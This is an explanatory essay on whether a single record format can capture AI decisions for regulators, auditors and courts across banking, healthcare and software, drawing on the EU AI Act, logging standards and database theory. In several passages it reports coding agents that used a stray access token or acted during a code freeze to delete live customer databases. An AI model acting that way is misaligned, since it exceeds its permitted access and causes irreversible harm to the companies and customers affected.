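# Whether one schema can record AI decisions for oversight in every domain

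## What a schema does to the record of a decision

A decision record is the stored data about one decision that an AI system made or shaped. The system may have refused someone credit, placed a patient in a hospital queue, removed a post or run a command as a software agent, or it may have influenced such a decision. Overseers (regulators, auditors, courts) use these records to check decisions, often months later and without access to the system.

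A schema is a fixed list of the fields a record must or may have, with the values each field accepts. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) counts more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions. A domain-independent schema is meant to be used unchanged in every sector, so that an overseer could read a bank's records and a hospital's with the same tools. It is still unclear whether one schema can do that and still hold what overseers in each sector need to know.

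### How a decision becomes a record

Someone first chooses the schema's fields, usually long before the decision happens. In *ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for AI systems that coordinate patient care, the record has fields for the event that triggered the decision, the version of the care pathway, and each piece of evidence with its strength and any contraindications. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which covers AI systems that write descriptions of an organisation's data, the record has fields for the outcome, numerical scores before and after human review, and every edit a person made. Each list suits its own work, but a contraindications field would be empty in a data catalogue.

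The designer then decides whether each field accepts free text, a number, a date, or a choice from a list. A list makes records easy to count, and it fixes in advance which differences between cases get recorded. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification in medicine and government, define a classification system as "a set of boxes" into which people put things in order to do some kind of work. Ideally the boxes follow one consistent principle, do not overlap, and leave nothing out. No working system that Bowker and Star examined met these conditions, and they doubted that any could.

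Last, a person or a program fills in the fields. This step also takes judgement, and two people may pick different values for the same case. Coder agreement measures how often people (or models) independently choose the same value for the same case.

An incident from April 2026 shows how much can change between an event and its record. PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent working in the company's test environment ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live customer database. The company's founder said the cloud provider's setup allowed the deletion without confirmation. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that describes AI incidents from all sectors in the same fields. In the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes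 PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the values under "Industries" are "Real estate" and "IT infrastructure and hosting". The AI-generated summary describes PocketOS as a "rental management platform", which may be how a car rental business ended up under real estate. A count of AI incidents in the property sector based on this field would include this one. The stray token and the missing confirmation, which matter most to someone trying to prevent a repeat, have no field. The OECD does not present these entries as its official view, and an incident monitor holds less detail than a company's own logs, but the three steps are the same in both.

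### Three example decisions

The three cases below are invented.

An applicant asks a bank for a loan to buy a used car, with the car as collateral. The bank's scoring model gives the application 580 points, below the pass mark of 600. A loan officer who could override the model looks at the score and lets the refusal stand. The age of the car and the short time the applicant has had a bank account lowered the score most, but the bank's refusal form has no box for the age of a car.

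A doctor orders a chest scan for a patient with a cough and leaves the order's priority field blank. After the scan, a program that sorts the radiologists' queue gives it an urgency score of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, without an explanation, and ranks it as not urgent. Nobody changes the ranking. Three days later, a radiologist opens the scan and finds a blood clot in the lung.

An employee of a small company tells a coding agent to clear out old test accounts. The agent hits a login error, finds a working password in another file and deletes the records of 4,000 real customers. The log lists every command and when it ran. When the employee asks what happened, the agent writes an apologetic account of its reasons.

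Besides the PocketOS deletion, Fortune (2025) reported that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the running system. The PocketOS agent, too, explained itself only when the founder asked. Live Science cautions that AI systems generate such explanations from patterns in their training data and from the current conversation. Such an explanation records what the agent wrote afterwards, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent ran the command.

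### Agreement on structure and agreement on meaning

Two records agree in structure if both have, say, a "reason" field in the same place and format, and in meaning if both use "reason" in the same sense. Structural agreement is far easier to get. Under the definition in a clinical trials glossary from ACRP, an association of clinical researchers, a data exchange is syntactically successful when it follows the structural rules, "whether or not sensible meaning is preserved". SEMIC's *Introduction to interoperability*, a handbook from a European Commission initiative on shared vocabularies, gives the example of a data tag that reads "bank". Neither software nor people can tell from the tag alone what sort of bank it refers to.

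Health informatics has long made the same distinction. In *Definition of Interoperability* (2013), from the health information technology association HIMSS, "structural" exchange fixes the format of messages. "Semantic" exchange, one level higher, adds coded vocabulary so that the receiving system can interpret the data. According to SNOMED International's *semantic interoperability*, shared meaning requires both a design for the record and a vocabulary to fill it with.

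The content of the "reason" field differs in each of the three cases. If US law applies to the loan, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons for a refusal to be the principal factors that the lender actually scored or considered. The lender cannot just tell applicants that they missed the passing score, but it can list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against them.

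The order for the scan might follow the standard of HL7, a body that writes formats for health data. The standard defines the reason for an order as the justification for requesting the service, often for billing. The recorded reason would therefore be "cough", from which an overseer could learn why the doctor ordered the scan but not why the program put it at the back of the queue.

The agent's log might use the field names in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* conventions for monitoring AI software. One field, "finish_reasons", records why the model stopped generating text, and a typical value is "stop". The value would be the same whether the model had written a sensible command or one that deleted the records of 4,000 customers.

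A program that checks only whether the "reason" field is filled in would pass all three records. A table built from these records to show the most common reasons for AI decisions would count car ages, coughs and stop signals together.

Blank fields and numbers in a record can be ambiguous. HL7 allows four priorities for an order, "routine", "urgent", "asap" and "stat". It treats a missing value as normal priority, which is also how it defines "routine". If a hospital's software fills the blank with "routine" when it copies a doctor's order, nobody can tell from the copy whether the doctor chose that priority or left the field blank. OpenTelemetry warns that an evaluation score of 1 could mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another.

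Even a single sector may leave room for two meanings. The CFPB accepts several methods for finding the principal reasons behind a credit score. One compares the applicant, factor by factor, with the average of people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another compares the applicant with the average of all applicants. With invented points for the refused loan, the two methods disagree:

| Factor | Applicant | Average at or just above pass mark | Average of all applicants |
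|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the car | 10 | 25 | 40 |
| Time with a bank account | 12 | 30 | 35 |

The applicant falls 15 points short on the car and 18 on the account under the first method, so the account is the leading reason. Under the second method the gaps are 30 and 23, so the leading reason is the car. A bank that records only the leading reason could lawfully record either, and a regulator comparing two banks would mistake a difference in method for a difference between applicants.

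### Five oversight questions

An oversight question is a question that an overseer wants a record to answer. Five of them come up across sectors.

1. Who was responsible? After the deletion, an investigator may look at the employee who gave the instruction, whoever left the password in a file, the maker of the agent, the developer of the model underneath it, and the company hosting the data. HL7's order has a field for the one party with responsibility for activating the request. In the scan case that is the doctor, who had no part in the ranking.
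2. What happened, and in what order? The scan has at least four times that matter: when the doctor signed the order, when the hospital took the scan, when the program ranked it and when the radiologist opened it. A record with a single time field cannot show where the three days went.
3. Why was the decision made this way? The loan applicant wants to know whether it was the car or the bank account.
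4. Can the person affected contest it? The applicant needs something specific to dispute and someone to send the dispute to. A US lender that does not give its reasons at once must tell a consumer that they can ask for them within 60 days. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* recommends that a record be invalid unless it has a named reviewer, the model and prompt versions, and a rationale for each human intervention.
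5. Can an overseer count and compare decisions? A regulator may ask whether the bank turns down older cars more often in one district than in another, or whether the hospital's program ranks women's scans lower than men's.

A record that suits the last question can make the two before it harder to answer. A loan officer's paragraph about the car may be the best available answer to "why", but no program can reliably count it alongside ten thousand others. A code is easy to count but may leave out the detail that the applicant would dispute.

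How many questions can be answered from a record depends heavily on whether its designers had those questions in mind. *Brain API* (2026) describes a control layer that ranks the actions open to an AI agent and takes the highest-ranked one that company policy allows. The paper poses six questions an auditor might ask after the fact and tries to answer them from the record alone. All six could be answered from the control layer's record, but only two on average from the log of an ordinary policy checker. Such a checker receives one proposed action and admits or rejects it, so its log cannot include the alternatives. The control layer's perfect score is unsurprising, since the same people designed the questions and the record. The paper also recomputed ten decisions from the record and got the same choice each time. This shows that each choice followed from the recorded ranking, but it doesn't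 test whether the ranking was good.

### Fitting a schema to a case

A terminology is a controlled list of coded concepts from which people choose a field's values. HL7's four priorities are a very small terminology. The procedure code in the scan order could come from SNOMED CT, a large clinical terminology.

An ontology goes further by formally defining the kinds of things in a subject and the relations between them. SEMIC, for example, resolves the ambiguous "bank" tag by defining a bank as a kind of organisation with a board of directors and a headquarters location. For the scan, an ontology could state that a doctor's order and a program's ranking are different kinds of thing, each with its own author and reason. An upper ontology covers only the most general kinds, such as object and process, and is meant to sit above the ontologies of all domains.

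A residual category is a value, such as "other", for cases that fit no listed value. The first sample refusal form in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* lists 23 reasons and then "Other, specify". None of the 23 is the age of a car. The closest is "Value or type of collateral not sufficient", but under the instructions, checking the closest reason does not satisfy the rule if the lender actually used a different factor. The bank can tick "other" and write in the car's age. The applicant then gets an accurate reason, but anyone who counts only the ticked boxes can't distinguish this case from refusals for other unlisted reasons.

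The bank can instead add an extension, which is a field or code that a user creates because the standard has none that fits. The CFPB tells lenders to add reasons they commonly use. If one bank adds "age of vehicle" and another adds "car too old", both forms are accurate, but a program that compares codes will treat the two reasons as unrelated.

A profile is a published set of restrictions and extensions that adapts a standard to one use. HL7 Europe's profile for imaging orders includes an extension for the reason behind the request. The extension's definition, including its mention of billing, matches the one in the newer version of the main standard word for word. A hospital network could write a stricter profile that makes the priority field compulsory, which would have prevented the doctor in the scan case from leaving it blank.

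A mapping is a rule that translates records or codes from one scheme into another. HL7's *FHIR Imaging ServiceRequest Profile IG* (2025), still a draft, maps the description of a requested procedure in DICOM, the standard for medical images, onto HL7's own order format. Suppose the hospital maps HL7's four priorities onto the two that its ranking program uses, so that "routine" becomes "not urgent" and the other three become "urgent". Nobody can then tell from the mapped records which patients were emergencies. There is a formal test for this kind of loss.

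### Four positions

Proposals for recording AI decisions differ in what they standardize across sectors. One approach uses a single schema everywhere, with the same fields and permitted values in a bank, a hospital and a software company. A second gives each domain its own schema, written around the questions its overseers ask. A third has a small common core that every record shares, and each sector adds what it needs through extensions and profiles. A fourth keeps the full record, which is everything captured about the decision, such as inputs, documents and transcripts, and structures it only when someone has a question about the decision.

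## The case for one schema across all sectors

The case for a single schema everywhere rests on problems that overseers and firms have when every system keeps its own kind of log. EU law and two draft standards deal with some of these problems. In April 2026, a researcher published a complete schema that any sector could use.

### What overseers and firms would gain

Some overseers work across sectors. A data protection authority might receive complaints about a bank's scoring model and about the model a hospital uses to order its queue. If both organisations record human overrides in the same field, the authority can use one program to calculate how often staff changed each model's output. Otherwise someone first has to find out whether a "manual review" at the bank is the same kind of event as a "reprioritisation" at the hospital.

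A shared format also helps an investigator follow a decision through several systems. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a fraud check in which a model scores a payment at 0.72, just below the 0.75 at which a separate rule would send it for review. The payment goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. To find the fault, an investigator needs to see the score, the threshold and the rule's result together, but the model and the rules may log in different formats and keep their logs for different lengths of time.

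A bank could solve that problem alone by using one format for all its systems. The problem is harder when the chain of systems extends beyond one firm. In the hypothetical deletion of 4,000 customer records, each company involved, from the maker of the agent to the host of the data, might hold part of the evidence. These companies don't share a sector whose schema they could all adopt.

With a single schema, developers would also need to write only one program to find missing fields or altered records. Converting records between formats would take less work too. Twenty-five formats make 300 pairs, and overseers would need a mapping for each pair to convert records directly. With a common format in the middle, 25 mappings are enough, although each can lose information.

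Firms have their own reasons to want a standard. According to *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, the relevant laws prescribe what to record but don't provide a data model, so the designers of each system derive their own fields from the legal text. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the EU AI Act in July 2026, names late technical standards as one reason compliance with the Act has been more burdensome than expected. This is a good argument for having standards soon, but sectoral standards would also meet that need.

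### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act has one logging rule for high-risk AI systems in many different sectors. As the text in the European Commission's *Article 12* shows, these systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs have to serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification
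- helping the provider monitor the system once it is on the market
- helping the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation.

For most systems, the article does not list fields or specify a file format. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. Logs for these systems must contain at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A bank could not fill in most of these fields for a loan, because a scoring model has no reference database and finds no matches. EU lawmakers may have specified fields only for this use because they considered it especially dangerous, in which case their choice would be weak evidence about whether a general list is possible.

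Article 12 does not apply yet, so overseers have no experience of enforcing it from which to judge how well a general logging rule works. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, after the July amendment the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses of AI in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Before the amendment, all of the Act's rules were due to apply by 2 August 2027. Credit scoring is in Annex III, so a bank in the EU would have to comply first. A program that ranks scans could follow eight months later if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Neither annex obviously covers an agent that clears out test accounts.

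The amendment also gives more weight to sectoral law. Where a product law already protects people equally well, the Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, AI in machinery moves largely out of the Act's high-risk regime, and the Commission must write the equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation. But the amendment's preamble calls for new standards, built on the Act's general ones, for firms that must follow both the Act and a product law. EU lawmakers evidently want common requirements but are willing to put them in each sector's law.

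### Two draft standards for logging

Standards bodies are turning Article 12 into technical requirements through two connected drafts. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European one connects it to the AI Act. This connection could matter a great deal to firms, because they may be presumed to comply with the law if they follow the European standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies once the Commission has reviewed a published standard, found that it reflects the Act accurately, and had a reference to it published in the EU's Official Journal.

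Neither standard was final in June 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, an undated entry in a catalogue of technology standards, also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

The contents list in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition of an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, gives an idea of what the standard covers. Some log entries come from ordinary operation, such as a software failure, an unusual input value, or a user's request and its result. Others come from automated monitoring, which may detect unwanted bias or drift in a model's behaviour. Human oversight can also trigger an entry. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, mentions time stamps, component identifiers, error codes with severity, and the retries and fallbacks that follow a failure.

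Much of this is information about malfunctions. In the loan and scan cases, both models ran and produced a score, so nothing malfunctioned in that sense. The error fields would be empty, and the log might hold little more than a request, a result and a time. VDE also notes that the draft "does not impose a fixed schema". An informative annex has a sample data structure that firms can adapt, but they can comply without using it.

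The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Its scope is "not specific to any particular sector". It sets requirements for how a firm identifies the events it should log and keeps reassessing them, rather than giving every firm the same list. It relies on a companion standard for risk management. Two hospitals that assess the risks of the same ranking program differently could presumably log different events and both comply. Remote biometric identification again has its own clause, with headings that match the four items in Article 12.

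Both drafts would give firms in every sector a common way to set up logging, but firms would still choose most of the fields, so an authority could not compare their records.

### The Decision Event Schema

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* goes further and specifies the fields. Its author, the independent researcher Oleg Solozobov, observes that four kinds of tools and frameworks each cover part of a decision. Machine learning software logs the model, policy engines log the rules, monitoring tools log the health of the system, and governance frameworks prescribe documentation. His Decision Event Schema puts all of this into one record per decision. The record has a version number and six groups of fields, and the paper pairs each group with a way evidence tends to deteriorate over time.

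The first group, `decision_context`, holds what went into the decision. For the car loan, it contains an ID, the type of decision, the trigger (the application) and a list of inputs, such as the age of the car and the time with a bank account, each with its source and version. For personal data, the default is to store a hash, a fixed-length code computed from the value. An auditor can use the hash to check that nobody has changed the input, but cannot read the input from it. A hash would be of little use to a regulator who wants to know whether the bank rejects loans for older cars more often. For inputs that auditors will need to read, the paper recommends encryption instead.

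`decision_logic` records how the system reached its output. Designers classify the logic as rules, machine learning, a policy engine, a human decision or a hybrid. The bank's logic is a hybrid because it combines a model's score with a pass mark. Its full record would contain the model's ID, the score of 580, the model's confidence, the rules with their versions, and how the system combined the score and the rules. The schema has a field for alternative outputs but none for how much each input lowered the score, so the bank would have to add one to record that the age of the car mattered most.

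`decision_boundary` connects a decision to others. It lists the earlier decisions that fed into this one, the systems expected to use the result, and what should happen if a connection fails. The hospital could store the doctor's order and the program's ranking as two linked records to keep the reason for the scan separate from the basis for the ranking. Solozobov found no earlier source that treats these connections as a separate requirement.

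`decision_quality_indicators` contains the system's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, the date of its last calibration, the share of expected inputs that were present, and a risk level from low to critical. A confidence score of 0.9 from a bank's model is comparable to 0.9 from a hospital's model only if both models are right about equally often when they give that score.

A yes-or-no field in `human_override_record` records whether a person overrode the system. If so, the record must also contain the original output, the new output, the time, the person (under a pseudonym) and the reason. The value is "false" for the loan, because the officer looked at the score and let the refusal stand, and also for the scan, which nobody looked at for three days. The validation rules do not require the bank to mention the officer. An authority that compared the two records would see no difference in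 human oversight. The paper acknowledges that the field cannot show whether oversight was meaningful.

The last group, `temporal_metadata`, contains the time of the decision, a sequence number and a hash chain. Each record includes a hash of the one before it, so anyone who alters an old record breaks the chain from that point on. Information that arrives later, such as the radiologist's discovery of the blood clot, goes into a new record linked to the old one. The paper presents tamper resistance as a requirement of Article 12, although that article does not mention tampering.

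### The minimum record

Only ten fields are always compulsory. With invented values, the shortest valid records for the loan and the scan could look like this:

| Field | Loan | Scan |
|---|---|---|
| Schema version | 0.3.0 | 0.3.0 |
| Decision ID | a unique code | a unique code |
| Decision type | fintech:credit_scoring | healthcare:triage_decision |
| Type of logic | hybrid | machine learning |
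| Output | refused | not urgent |
| Human override | false | false |
| Time of decision | 4 May, 10:12 | 6 May, 15:40 |
| Sequence number | 20,817 | 5,512 |
| Hash chain | hashes of this record and the previous one | hashes of this record and the previous one |
| Evidence tier | lightweight | lightweight |

The same ten fields fit both decisions, so an overseer could use one program to check both sets of records for gaps and alterations, count the decisions and calculate how often people overrode them. But the fields do not identify the system that made the decision or the person responsible, and they contain no reasons. Each sector also defines its own decision types, with a prefix such as "healthcare", and the schema has no common list of outputs. The values that mean the same in both columns are mostly bookkeeping. Even classifying the type of logic takes some judgement. The hospital's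 engineers could call their program a hybrid because a cut-off turns 0.12 into "not urgent".

Larger records are possible, and the evidence tier shows how much a firm chose to keep. A lightweight record takes up roughly 200 to 500 bytes. A sampled record, at 2 to 5 kilobytes, adds the inputs and an abbreviated account of the logic. A full record in the schema's sense has all six groups and takes up 5 to 20 kilobytes. (It is still a structured summary, not a full record in the wider sense.)

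The tiers exist because detailed records slow down fast systems. The paper estimates that a simple hash chain on a single worker could handle only 3 to 13 of the largest records per second, compared with 20,000 to 100,000 on specialised secure hardware. These rough figures come from dividing published benchmarks by an assumed slowdown factor of 10 to 50. A lender that decides a few hundred car loans a day could keep the largest record for each one, but a payment network checking for fraud probably could not do so for every transaction.

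A firm has to choose the tier before anyone knows which decisions will matter. If the hospital kept detailed records only for scans that its program rated as risky, the scan with the blood clot would get the shortest record. The paper reduces this problem by recommending at least a sampled record for every decision by a system that the AI Act classes as high-risk. But the schema does not enforce this recommendation, so a lightweight record still passes its checks.

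### How well the schema has been tested

Solozobov searched four research databases for earlier formats and included only those with a published, machine-readable list of fields. He found more than 25, and none covered all four layers. This result is less impressive because he defined the layers himself and then designed a schema to cover them.

The overlap between the existing formats is better evidence for a common schema. The paper describes one format for clinical AI, one for connected devices and one for authorising the actions of AI agents. Their designers were working on different problems, but all three formats use hashes and record a time, an outcome, and the model or policy behind it. The outcomes have less in common. The clinical format stores a model's finding with a confidence score, while the agent format stores whether the system permitted, deferred or denied an action.

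Nobody has yet shown that the Decision Event Schema works in practice. The paper evaluates it by comparing its fields with those of other formats and estimating its speed from other systems' benchmarks. The paper reports no deployment, and no auditor has tried to answer questions from the schema's records. A test with records from a bank and a hospital would be much more informative, particularly if auditors chose the questions.

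In any sector, the schema can record less about how some types of AI system reach their decisions. For a rule engine, the record can list every rule that led to a decision. A neural network does not keep a list of rules or of alternatives it considered. For such systems, the schema records what the paper calls the authorization envelope: the inputs, the model's version, its output and confidence, and whether a person could or did intervene. An investigator can learn what the bank allowed the model to do, but not how the model arrived at 580. The paper says firms would need separate explanation methods to meet the EU's data protection rules on automated decisions.

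In the follow-up paper, Solozobov rated how well different kinds of systems can fill the six groups. Rule engines fill five by design, and the sixth needs extra software for the hash chain. Systems that combine models and rules fill the groups partially, conventional machine learning minimally, and AI agents not at all. The first paper listed most groups as fully recordable for machine learning. The follow-up ratings appear to cover only what a system supplies without additional logging, which would explain the difference.

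The result for agents is the most serious, since companies now give agents much of the work that fixed software used to do. An agent splits a task into steps and may pass some of them to other agents or outside services, so there may be no single event that counts as the decision. In the deletion case, the decision could be the agent's choice to search for a password, its use of the password, or the final command. The schema may therefore transfer more easily from a bank's rule engine to a hospital's than to the bank's own agent.

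### Provenance graphs, agent records and incident reports

W3C PROV, a 2013 standard from the body that develops web standards, is more general still. It describes where something came from as a graph with three kinds of nodes: entities, activities and agents. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, such as a person or an organisation. In the scan case, the image and the ranking are entities, and the program's run is an activity. The graph shows that the run used the image and generated the ranking. The same three kinds would also work for the loan, much as an upper ontology is supposed to fit every domain.

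PROV is good at tracing an output back to its inputs and to the people involved. Huynh and colleagues' 2020 work, discussed in the Decision Event Schema paper, used it to generate plain-language explanations of automated decisions. But Car and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the standard has no specific classes for the motives behind an action. PROV also has no dedicated place for a human override or for the quality of a decision. Anyone who wants to record these has to add them, and two sectors could easily add them differently.

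The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, received drafts on agent records in 2026. These drafts address the kind of system the Decision Event Schema works worst for. However, anyone can submit a draft, and it has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it.

A common format already exists for AI incident reports. The OECD's framework has 29 elements, and a working draft of ISO/IEC 25870 has 36. Incident reports are easier to standardize than decision records because incidents are much rarer than decisions, and a person usually describes them afterwards, when it is clearer what mattered. A bank's software has to fill in a decision record at the moment of each refusal, thousands of times, without knowing which applicants will complain. Success with incident reports would therefore be only weak evidence that a common decision record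 can work. Incident reports also have trouble with categories. The PocketOS entry, for example, put a car rental software company under real estate.

### The objection that there are too many common formats

One objection to proposing another common format is that several already exist, and a common format reduces 300 mappings to 25 only if everyone agrees on the same one. If some firms choose PROV, others the Decision Event Schema and others an IETF draft, overseers must handle those three formats as well as the original ones.

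Supporters can reply that many of these formats do different jobs and work together. CloudEvents, a standard envelope for sending event data between systems, could carry a Decision Event Schema record unchanged. The decision logs of Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine, map onto part of the schema with little work. The European logging draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 instead of duplicating it, under a 1991 agreement between ISO and its European counterpart CEN to avoid parallel work. A regulator can also end the competition between formats by imposing one, as the EU has done for online platforms' moderation decisions.

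This reply is convincing for times, identifiers, versions and hashes, where existing formats are already similar, but weaker for outputs and reasons. The drafts that could gain legal weight under Article 12 do not standardize those fields. The Decision Event Schema, which has no legal standing, lets each sector supply its own outputs and has no field for the factors behind a model's score. A regulator imposing one format would still have to decide on a list of reasons that both a bank and a hospital could use.

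## The case for a separate schema in each domain

People who favour separate schemas doubt that a bank and a hospital could ever share a useful list of reasons. Their argument runs as follows:

1. What matters about a decision depends on the question someone asks about it.
2. Overseers in different domains ask different questions.
3. A fixed set of fields answers some questions and leaves others open.
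4. So one schema for all domains will fail some overseers.

Almost as a matter of logic, any fixed set of fields cannot answer some questions, and database theory provides an exact test for this. The argument is weakest on whether questions divide by domain, which is harder to determine.

### Records and their purposes

In the 1980s, engineers built expert systems by turning specialists' knowledge into rules that a program could apply. Many researchers looked for a way to write down a field's knowledge once and use it for any purpose. Bylander and Chandrasekaran (1987), in *Generic Tasks for Knowledge-Based Reasoning*, argued that this search was futile because the best way to represent knowledge depends on the task and on how the program reasons. They called this the interaction problem, and summarized it as "Knowledge is dependent on its use" in an earlier version of the paper, which appeared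 in AAAI's *Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop* (1986).

One of their examples is fault-finding. A program that diagnoses faults needs rules that lead from symptoms to malfunctions, while a program that predicts symptoms needs rules that lead the other way. Both sets of rules describe the same machine, but a program that applies them together can draw unsupported conclusions. If someone enters that a car's battery is flat, the program predicts dim headlights. It then treats the dim headlights as a sign of a faulty alternator, although it has no new evidence.

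Bylander and Chandrasekaran argued from experience with expert systems and ran no experiment. They were writing about rules, whereas a decision record mostly contains facts, which are easier to reuse. An applicant, an auditor and a statistician can all use the age of a car. The interaction problem affects a schema earlier, when its designer decides which facts to keep. Bylander and Chandrasekaran observed that nobody collects everything about a domain, because it would take too long "and we humans are too lazy anyway". People collect what they need for the task they have in mind.

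Bowker and Star reached a similar view by studying organisations' records. They point out that a public health official wants to know about even one case of plague, but one case is irrelevant to a statistician. They also describe a 1986 study by Gerson and Star of the codes that a health insurer used for medical procedures. Doctors wanted very detailed codes so they could charge for each procedure separately. Hospital administrators and data entry staff wanted fewer, broader codes, which were quicker to use. Outsiders saw only the finished forms and the codebook, so they could not tell that anyone had disagreed.

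Some limits on a schema come from the form used to record the data, whatever questions people want to answer. The first International Classification of Diseases had about 200 diseases because no more would fit on the census sheets of the time.

### An exact test

A schema lets a reader answer a question about a decision from its record alone only if all decisions with identical records have the same answer.

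In symbols, let s(d) be the record of a decision d under schema s, and let q(d) be the true answer to question q about that decision. The schema answers the question when, for all possible decisions d₁ and d₂,

s(d₁) = s(d₂) implies q(d₁) = q(d₂).

Database researchers call this property determinacy and apply it to views, which are the results of a fixed query on a larger database. *Datalog Rewritings of Regular Path Queries using Views* (2015) gives an example with two tiny databases, one containing a single point and the other a path of two links. The view is empty for both, but the question has a different answer in each, so the view does not determine the answer. *Monotone Rewritability and the Analysis of Queries, Views, and Rules* (2024) is about finding a function that computes the answer from the view. Such a function exists exactly when no two databases have the same view but different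 answers.

The test covers all possible decisions, including ones that never happened. Every decision record has a unique ID, so no two records in a bank's files are identical, and a test limited to those files would pass any schema. The test should instead compare a decision the bank made with another it could have made that would have produced the same record, including its ID.

A schema can also pass the test and be useless to an auditor. If the bank stores only a hash of the applicant's bank statements, the record formally determines their contents, because different statements give different hashes, but the auditor cannot read them. The same distinction appears in *Datalog Rewritings of Regular Path Queries using Views*, where determinacy guarantees that some function gives the answer, but the function may be impossible to write in a particular query language or too slow to compute.

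One pair of decisions is enough to show that a schema fails, but showing that it passes is harder because it takes an argument about every possible decision. For databases, no general procedure can decide whether a view has enough information to answer a query, even for very simple kinds of views and queries. A record with ten fields is much simpler than a database, so people can usually check it by hand.

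Records are sometimes meant to fail the test. Database designers also use views to protect privacy, and a loan record should not let a reader determine the applicant's religion.

### How much a code leaves out

Many records narrow an answer without settling it. Conditional entropy measures, in bits, the uncertainty that remains after someone reads the record. It is zero if the record settles the answer. For a yes-or-no question it is at most 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

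In an invented case, a bank refuses 1,000 loans and gives all of them the same reason code, "criteria not met". It refused 100 of these applicants only because papers were missing, and they might get the loan if they sent the papers in. A regulator wants to know which applicants they are. The uncertainty that remains after reading the code is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits per application.

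This is also the uncertainty the regulator started with, since the regulator learns nothing from a code that is the same for everyone. A regulator who guessed that no papers were missing would be right in 900 of 1,000 cases, but wrong about every applicant who could have fixed the problem.

One yes-or-no field, "refused only because papers were missing", removes all of the uncertainty, but the wording is important. If the bank called the field "papers missing" instead, and 60 of the other 900 applicants had also left out a document but were refused for their debts, the field would be "yes" for 160 people. The regulator still could not tell which 100 of them could have fixed the problem.

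| What the record contains | Remaining uncertainty per application |
|---|---|
| The shared reason code | 0.469 bits |
| The code and "papers missing" | 0.153 bits |
| The code and "refused only because papers were missing" | 0 bits |

US lenders have to distinguish between applications they lacked the information to decide and applications they decided to refuse. "Credit application incomplete" is the first reason on the CFPB's sample refusal form. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, says a lender may give this reason if missing information left it unable to decide. A lender that had enough information to decide and then refused must give the actual reasons, even if the application was incomplete.

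Entropy is an average, so it gives little weight to rare cases. If one in 1,000 scans that a program ranked as not urgent shows a blood clot, the uncertainty about whether a given scan shows one is only 0.011 bits. By this measure, a record that omits the clot loses almost no information. Bowker and Star's statistician might accept that loss, but the health official would not. Entropy is useful for comparing two schemas on the same question, but not for deciding which questions matter.

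### The test applied to three decisions

The table applies the test to the Decision Event Schema's ten-field minimum records for the refused loan, the scan with the blood clot and the deletion of customer accounts. For the deletion, it assumes the company made one record for the agent's final command, with "accounts deleted" as the output. For each unanswered question, the last column gives two cases that would have produced the same record.

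| Decision | Question | Answered? | Cases with the same record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | What was the outcome, and when? | Yes | |
| Loan | Did a person replace the system's result? | Yes | |
| Loan | Which factors led to the refusal? | No | An old car; a short time with a bank account |
| Loan | Did the loan officer look at the application? | No | The officer read it and agreed; the officer never opened it |
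| Scan | How did the program rank it, and when? | Yes | |
| Scan | Why did the doctor order it? | No | A lingering cough; sudden chest pain |
| Scan | How long did it wait for a radiologist? | No | Ten minutes; three days |
| Deletion | When did the agent delete the accounts? | Yes | |
| Deletion | Whose accounts were they? | No | Unused test accounts; 4,000 real customers |
| Deletion | Where did the agent get the password? | No | From the employee; from an unrelated file |

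An overseer can use the ten fields to answer much the same questions in all three cases. Most of the unanswered questions apply to only one kind of decision. For example, the source of a password is irrelevant to a loan decision, and the wait for a radiologist is irrelevant to a deletion. The exception is whether a person looked at the case, which an overseer might ask about any of the three.

An overseer can count only on what the schema requires. A larger record could include the doctor's reason as an input. The schema also leaves the wording of the output open, so the company could have written "4,000 customer accounts deleted", but another company could write "accounts deleted" and still have a valid record.

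A format for one kind of system can standardize more specific fields. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* describes a log for AI agents with fields for the target of an action and its "blast radius", engineers' term for how much damage an action could do. If filled in correctly, these fields would have separated test accounts from real customers, but blast radius would be hard to define for a refused car loan. The same paper describes a clinical log that shows whether a radiologist signed off on an AI system's finding or ignored it, which helps a hospital tell a model's error from a clinician's.

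### The reasons US lenders must give

Lending, for example, has rules that require particular facts. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender must disclose the reasons for its decision, such as "age of automobile," even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with creditworthiness.

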